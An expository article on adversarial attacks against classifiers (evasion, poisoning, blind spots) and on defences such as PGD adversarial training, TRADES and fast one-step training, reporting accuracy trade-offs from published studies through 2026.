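# Training classifiers to resist adversarial inputs and boundary manipulation, and what it costs in accuracy

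## How classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into cats, trucks and ships. Developers collect training data, which are inputs labeled with their correct classes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. Each input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel or the count of every word, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A trained classifier divides that space into regions, and the surface where its output changes from one class to another is its decision boundary.

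Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. This measure is sensible as long as later inputs come from the same source as the training data, but spammers and malware authors have a strong incentive to send inputs that differ from that data. Changes to training can make a classifier harder to fool, but they tend to lower its clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is avoidable.

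### Evasion, poisoning and blind spots

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier as it is and alters an input, for instance by misspelling a telltale word in a spam email. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, edits or removes training points before training so that the learning algorithm puts the decision boundary in the wrong place, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. One attack they review targets a detector that raises an alarm whenever an input lies too far from the average of recent data. Because the detector keeps learning from new traffic, an attacker can feed it well-chosen points that gradually shift both the average and the boundary.

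In an old result that Papernot and colleagues restate, Kearns and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if an attacker controls more than ε/(1+ε) of the training data. For 90% accuracy, that limit is about 9%. Crude attacks need far more bad data to do serious damage. Against support vector machines, a family of classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, an attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40% of them. Starting with the points that the model classified most confidently reduced this to about 30%. Finding better poison takes a lot of computation, since the attacker has to retrain a classifier to test each candidate set of bad points.

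Boundary manipulation can also mean exploiting the boundary without touching the training data. In regions with hardly any training data, the algorithm can assign any class without much increase in the training loss, as Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns*. The label in such a region, called a blind spot, therefore depends on the algorithm rather than the data. An attacker who can move an input into a blind spot with the desired label succeeds without making the input resemble anything in the training data. Test accuracy will not reveal the problem, because it is an average over ordinary inputs, which rarely fall in blind spots. Papernot and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a classifier could score 100% on a test set and still be wrong throughout the regions that the data never reach.

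Some evasions succeed without exploiting a blind spot, because the classifier represents the altered input just like a training example of another class. In deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of computation, two images with nearly the same pixels can be far apart in the later layers. Biggio and Roli conclude that the defender must then retrain or redesign those layers, since fixing blind spots won't help.

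### From spam filters to image recognition

The earliest work on evasion concerned spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which they worked out the adversary's best strategy and then built the best classifier against it. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, report that the resulting filters beat standard ones in experiments. Lowd and Meek soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter and studied how much an attacker can learn about it from outside. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy that separated attacks on the training data from attacks on a finished model.

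These early attacks mostly dealt with linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight and add up the weights, so an attacker can simply start by changing the words with the largest weights. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov found that the most aggressive evasion they could devise got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear support vector machine. This seemed to confirm what people had hoped for some years, that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers directly in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They followed the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which the score changes fastest.

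Biggio and colleagues also tested PDF malware detectors, which counted keywords in a file's structure. An attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, and the nonlinear version could be evaded too, though less quickly. An attacker who had never seen the real classifier, and who trained a substitute on just 100 files, did nearly as well as one with full knowledge. The attack was much less effective against neural networks at first, because their score was almost flat far from the boundary and the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. It began to work there too after the researchers added a term that moved the altered file towards typical legitimate files.

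In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to understand what image-recognition networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to explain them.

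### Standard risk and robust risk

To compare defences one needs to say exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as damage. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong an answer is; the simplest gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The standard risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on inputs x with labels y from the data source D:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

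The robust risk replaces the loss at x with the worst loss that an attacker can cause near x:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input and ε is the limit on its size. The permitted changes form the perturbation set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attacker's best permitted change. With the 0-or-1 loss, the standard risk is one minus the clean accuracy, and the robust risk is one minus the robust accuracy. The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Modern adversarial training searches for the parameters that minimize the robust risk.

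The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ0, loosely called a norm, counts how many coordinates changed. On images, attacks under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit tend to produce a faint disturbance across the whole picture, while attacks under an ℓ1 limit tend to produce a few conspicuous specks.

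A classifier with two input coordinates can show how an attack works. It multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, adds the products, and answers "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. The input (0.5, −0.2) scores 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the answer is A. An attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.4, an ℓ∞ limit. Both weights are positive, so lowering both coordinates by the full 0.4 reduces the score most. The new input (0.1, −0.6) scores −0.3, so the answer changes to B. The score has fallen by 1.6, which is 0.4 times the sum of the weights.

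A value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known, because the norm affects how far the score can fall. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.4, the score can fall by at most 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26, and with an ℓ1 limit of 0.4, by at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. In both cases the score stays just above zero and the answer remains A.

The example also hints at why images are so easy to attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that if a linear classifier has n weights with average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift its score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99%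 after the worst change with ε = 0.25. They also made the broader claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave in a largely linear way. The arithmetic for linear classifiers doesn't establish this, but a quick attack built on the linear assumption worked on their networks, which is decent evidence for it.

Small norm-bounded changes are more a convenient threat model than a realistic one. A malware author needs the altered file to run, but doesn't need it to be close to the original. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this threat model is highly limited. They defend its use on the grounds that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. But high robust accuracy does not show that a classifier will resist attacks outside the perturbation set.

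### Why attacks give only an upper bound

A formula gives the worst change to the input for the linear classifier, but no such formula is known for deep networks. Computing a deep network's exact robust accuracy under the usual norms is NP-hard, and in practice infeasible for large models. Researchers instead search for harmful changes, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each iteration of PGD moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then moves it back into the perturbation set if it has left.

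An attack that finds a harmful change to an input proves that the classifier is vulnerable there, but a failed search does not prove that no such change exists. Robust accuracy as measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. More test data will not close the gap between measured and true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true risk and the risk that the attack finds. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but it is often very pessimistic.

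Stronger attacks sharply reduced the measured accuracy of some defences. PixelDefend, which had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) under the original kind of evaluation, fell below 10%. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training started at 47% and barely changed. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that seven of the nine defences it examined from one leading conference relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, an effect called gradient masking.

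Masking can arise unintentionally. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model's confidence in the right class approaches 100%. At high enough confidence, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and the attack stops making progress. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model where this happened almost everywhere. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's answers. A cross-entropy attack on the unscaled model measured its robust accuracy at 79.67%, while a broader set of attacks measured it at 40.22%. The model's designers had reported 43.17%, close to the lower figure.

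### AutoAttack and RobustBench

That broader set was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand, or could get away with tuning it badly. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same search on a different loss, which does not change when someone rescales the model's scores;
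- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because one can fail where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test. It is not the strongest possible attack, and Carlini and colleagues had already insisted that a serious evaluation must include adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

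In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard with fixed perturbation limits. For CIFAR-10, the limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, the limit is 4/255 in ℓ∞. The team rerun the evaluation themselves, flag results that look unreliable, and list a lower figure when somebody else's attack produces one. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with randomness in their answers, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such features often defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence of an excluded kind never appears on it.

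AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but AutoAttack scores are not always comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used fewer steps, three attacks and a quarter of the test images, and its scores came out about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, which is a tolerable difference. Differences between software implementations can be larger. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that the PGD variant inside AutoAttack was close to optimal in its original code but drastically weaker in one popular library. RobustBench also lists only defended models, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, so measuring how much a defence lowers accuracy requires a matching undefended model from elsewhere.

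### What a defence can change

A defender who controls training can intervene at several points. Adversarial training replaces ordinary examples with the most damaging versions that an attack on the current model can find. Certified training instead minimises a proven upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set, so a failed attack search cannot make the loss look lower than it is. Other methods add training examples in regions that had none, so that fewer regions keep an arbitrary label. Class enclosure assigns an input to a class only if the input lies in or near the region that the class's training data occupy. Robust regression, the main defence here against poisoning, limits how far any single data point can shift the fitted model.

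## Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the usual learning algorithm but changes the examples that it learns from. At each step, an attack alters a batch of training inputs to raise the current model's loss, and the algorithm then updates the model on the altered inputs with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its modern form by writing it as a single min-max problem:

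$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and the expression after "min" is the robust risk. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model in the ordinary way on the inputs the attack produces. If training brought the robust risk close to zero, hardly any permitted change to an input from the data source could fool the model.

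Updating the weights on the worst inputs might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst inputs change whenever the weights do. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies the update, because the gradient of the loss at the worst input, taken with respect to the weights, is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

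### One training step

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let it change each pixel by up to 8 on the 255-step brightness scale, in seven steps of size 2. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and shift every pixel by a random amount between −8 and 8, so that the search starts at a random place inside the perturbation set.
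2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the image back into the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means moving any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value back to exactly 8 away.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels, and update the weights.

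The second and third steps together are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. A pixel with an original brightness of 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The altered images are useful only once, because the next update changes the model and the attack has to start again.

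PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their results are reasonable evidence for this in the networks they tested, but not in networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

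### The exact answer for a linear model

For a linear classifier, the inner problem needs no search. Let the label y be +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and define the margin as y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is correct. The worst permitted change lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

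This follows from Hölder's inequality, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

In the earlier example, the weights were 3 and 1, the class A input (0.5, −0.2) had a margin of 1.3, and with ε = 0.4 only the ℓ∞ attacker could change the answer. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the weights are 4, √10 and 3. Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary, which is 1.3/4 = 0.325 in ℓ∞, 1.3/√10 ≈ 0.41 in ℓ2 and 1.3/3 ≈ 0.43 in ℓ1. Only the ℓ∞ distance is less than 0.4.

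Training uses a smooth loss, commonly log(1 + exp(−margin)). Under the ℓ∞ attack this becomes

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

and the loss on the example rises from 0.24 to 0.85. The attack moves the input to (0.1, −0.6). The first coordinate still favours class A, though only slightly, so the next update raises its weight a little. The second coordinate now counts heavily against class A, so its weight falls by more. In general, ℓ∞ adversarial training tends to remove weight from any coordinate whose typical evidence is smaller than ε, because the attacker can reverse that evidence. Many such coordinates together may be very informative on ordinary inputs, and a classifier that ignores them loses clean accuracy.

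The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles weight decay, an older technique that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training puts the term inside the loss function instead, so its effect fades once the margin is large, while weight decay continues to penalize large weights. On a deep network for MNIST, training got stuck at over 5% error with an ℓ1 weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025, but adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

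### From one attack step to several

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the solution for linear models to deep networks by treating the loss as linear near each input. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. They gave clean and altered images equal weight in training. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate against FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left error rates of 86% to 90%.

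Clean accuracy improved slightly in this experiment, with the error rate on ordinary digits falling from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. But robustness was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, and attacks with several smaller steps later defeated networks trained this way. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network can learn the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and still have no resistance to PGD. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD, so training on one step is reasonable.

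"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on seven-step PGD had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, about 8 percentage points below the 95.2% of the same network trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the training method is still the baseline for later work.

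Network size mattered a great deal. Some small networks that could learn the clean task assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. A boundary that keeps a box around each training point on the correct side has to bend more than one that only separates the points, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Some of a model's measured loss of accuracy may therefore be due to its size.

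### TRADES and the weight on robustness

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They began by splitting the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The equation follows from these definitions, since an attack succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong or because a permitted change makes it wrong. It doesn't imply that reducing one error must increase the other.

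Zhang and colleagues built a toy case in which robustness conflicts with accuracy. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and because attacks can't change its answer, its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible in this case.

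Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part of the error:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second measures how much the model's output can change when an attacker replaces x with x', and minimising it pushes the boundary away from the data. The attack starts from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero. The second term doesn't use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled data.

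1/λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, and tested each model with 20-step PGD. The last column below is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the boundary error measured with that attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
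| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As the weight increases, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but raises robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. The boundary error still falls by almost 6 points over that interval, but new natural errors offset more than half of that improvement. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

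On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 6 had 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same kind of attack. With a weight of 1, it beat that model on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%. An entry based on TRADES won the robustness challenge at NeurIPS 2018. A good part of the gap between TRADES and plain adversarial training turned out to depend on when training stopped.

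### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train deep networks for as long as their computing budget allows, because accuracy on test data tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that long adversarial training can instead reduce robust accuracy on test data, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept dropping.

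The same decline occurred on every dataset tested, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 37.0% to 5.2% under ℓ2 attacks. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and they lowered peak robust accuracy.

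TRADES also overfits. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%, so its published score depended on using a checkpoint from near the peak. When they stopped plain PGD training at its own peak, it reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack used for TRADES, slightly above the 56.6% Zhang and colleagues reported. The gain didn't depend on using test scores to pick the best model, which is a form of cheating. With 1,000 training images held out to decide when to stop, a smaller network scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when test images were used.

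Rice and colleagues then tried the standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, masking random patches of each image, and blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, these gave robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, all below the result from early stopping. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end, but it still fell between those two points. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement, to 59.8%. Early stopping takes almost no extra effort, so beating only a fully trained PGD baseline is weak evidence for a new defence.

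### The sudden collapse of one-step training

An attack with N steps needs N gradient computations before each weight update, so seven-step training takes roughly eight times as much computation as normal training. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so researchers were reluctant to give it up.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a small change could make FGSM training work. On CIFAR-10, starting FGSM from the unaltered image gave a model with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting from a random point in the perturbation set, with a step of 10/255 and the usual limit of 8/255, gave 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% robust accuracy. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 4,966 for Mądry and colleagues' original method, but most of that difference came from general techniques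 for faster training. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, so FGSM with a random start saved about 80% of the training time but lost 4.6 percentage points of robust accuracy.

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual, it can happen within one epoch (one pass through the training data). *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes an FGSM run in which accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the model still resisted FGSM. Pan repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these saves, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

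The rise in clean accuracy makes sense because the FGSM attack no longer works on the model, which is in effect training on clean data. FGSM and PGD changed images in similar directions before the collapse, but in unrelated directions afterwards. A developer who watched only the training loss would miss the collapse. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust model to a collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while about three quarters of the robust accuracy disappeared. Even a weak PGD test can mislead, since accuracy under three-step PGD was 86% after the collapse. A surprisingly small drop in accuracy after one-step training is therefore a reason to run a stronger attack.

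*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) proposes that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. Wong and colleagues had thought that it helped by giving the model more varied examples, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea and concluded that variety was not crucial. Their simpler explanation fits one of Wong and colleagues' own results, in which training with a step of 16/255, long enough to push every pixel to its limit, collapsed to 0.00% despite the random start. It also explains why random starts fail when ε is larger. Even at the usual ε, the protection may be temporary. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the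 random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Shortly before a collapse, a few of the supposedly adversarial training images begin to lower the loss instead of raising it, according to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The paper proposes a penalty on such images to prevent the collapse with little extra computation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both kinds of overfitting to the model forgetting features that several classes share. Its measure of shared features drops sharply when robust accuracy collapses, but the drop could as easily be a symptom of the collapse as a cause.

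### Cheaper training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep one-step training stable. Most add randomness, penalise unstable behaviour or adapt the size of the attack step (*SORA*, 2026). They were hard to compare because their inventors used different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 methods and used each to train the same network for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. For each run they kept the model with the best PGD score on held-out images, so plain FGSM does not score zero.

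| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| GAT (one-step) | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 s |
| NuAT (one-step) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET (one-step) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

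The one-step methods should be compared with PGD with weight averaging (a running average of the weights from recent updates), because they use averaging too. LIET comes within half a point of its robust accuracy and takes 37% as long, but loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy. GAT loses 1.3 points of robust accuracy and gains 2.7 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at least, the extra attack steps now have very little benefit.

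That conclusion holds less well on harder data. On CIFAR-100, PGD with averaging scored 26.90% under AutoAttack and LIET 26.64%, but GAT scored only 22.06% and NuAT 14.41%. Some methods also vary widely between runs. ELLE averaged 32% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs.

Pan's study of the collapse led to a different fix, which uses a running average of the weights because the average often stays robust when the current weights collapse. After every epoch, the method tests the model on held-out images and replaces the weights with the average if PGD accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. The underlying one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this safeguard and in none of four with it. The protected runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1.05 hours each, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

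The safeguard is sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch. The average had also deteriorated by then, and the final score was 7.94%. The safeguard doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Pan also co-wrote the benchmark and invented some of the methods in it, including LIET, so results from another group would be useful.

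Memory is a separate problem for large models, because training stores a gradient and other running values for every weight. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) proposed updating only a small part of a network already trained on other images. The method first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradients. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals in the network's main layers and freezes everything else.

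In a test on CIFAR-10, sparse fine-tuning updated 3.6% of the 85 million weights in ViT-B, a transformer network for images. It gave 82.55% accuracy on clean images and 41.61% under AutoAttack, while updating all the weights gave 85.04% and 41.16%. The network scored 96.26% on clean images without adversarial training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 14 points with the sparse method and about 11 with full updates. LoRA, a popular alternative that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, did worse on both measures, at 79.51% and 38.63%.

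The choice of weights matters. Updating a random 5% gave a robust accuracy of 11.92% under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.41% for the selected weights. Wang and colleagues fairly call these weights critical for robustness, but the weights also seem important for ordinary classification. Setting the 5% with the largest gradients to zero in a fully trained model cut its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

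Sparse fine-tuning cut peak memory by only about 15%, from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, and didn't change training time, because the computer still has to calculate every gradient before discarding most of them. The results were also weaker on two other transformers. Compared with full training, sparse fine-tuning lost 5 points of clean accuracy and 2 points of robust accuracy on the smaller ViT-S, and 4.6 and 2.7 points on Swin-B. It may be useful when memory is the bottleneck, but it doesn't solve the loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

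### Attacks outside the perturbation set

Adversarial training prepares a model for one type of perturbation, up to a chosen size. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it on perturbations just above that limit. The training objective does not require the decision boundary to be farther from an example than the chosen limit.

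An attack in a different norm from the one used in training can be just as damaging, as the linear formula shows. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, an attacker can lower the margin of a classifier with weights 4 and 0 by 1.6, and that of a classifier with weights 2 and 2 by the same amount, so ℓ∞ training penalizes both equally. Under an ℓ1 limit of 0.4, the attacker can lower the first classifier's margin by 1.6 but the second's by only 0.8. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore doesn't favor the second classifier, even though it is safer against ℓ1 attacks.

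Some protection carries over. The MNIST network kept quite good accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 4.5, which are big enough to confuse people. However, this accuracy was measured only against PGD, and a stronger ℓ2 attack might have lowered it. A developer who expects several kinds of attack should test each one directly.

Even a model that resists every change up to size ε has learned only about the neighbourhoods of its training points. In an image space with thousands of dimensions, these neighbourhoods cover almost none of the possible inputs, so most of the model's blind spots remain.

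## Training on a larger part of the input space

Adversarial training only searches within ε of the training points, but a developer can also add training points elsewhere. Each new labelled point raises the training loss if the model gets it wrong, so a larger and more varied training set leaves fewer regions where the label is arbitrary. Researchers have tried several sources of extra points:

- more labelled examples, which are reliable but expensive;
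- unlabelled examples, with labels predicted by a classifier;
- images from a generative model;
- transformed copies of existing examples, such as rotated, cropped or partly masked images;
- altered copies from several types of attack, so that training covers a larger perturbation set.

Most of these methods still run an attack at every training step and use the extra points only as additional starting points for the attack.

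### Why random examples cannot replace an attack

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the box of permitted ℓ∞ changes around a single image has 2^3072 corners, which is more than 10^924. No training set can cover a useful fraction of them. A random sample would soon include some harmful changes if they were common, but in high dimensions they can be extremely rare and still exist near almost every input.

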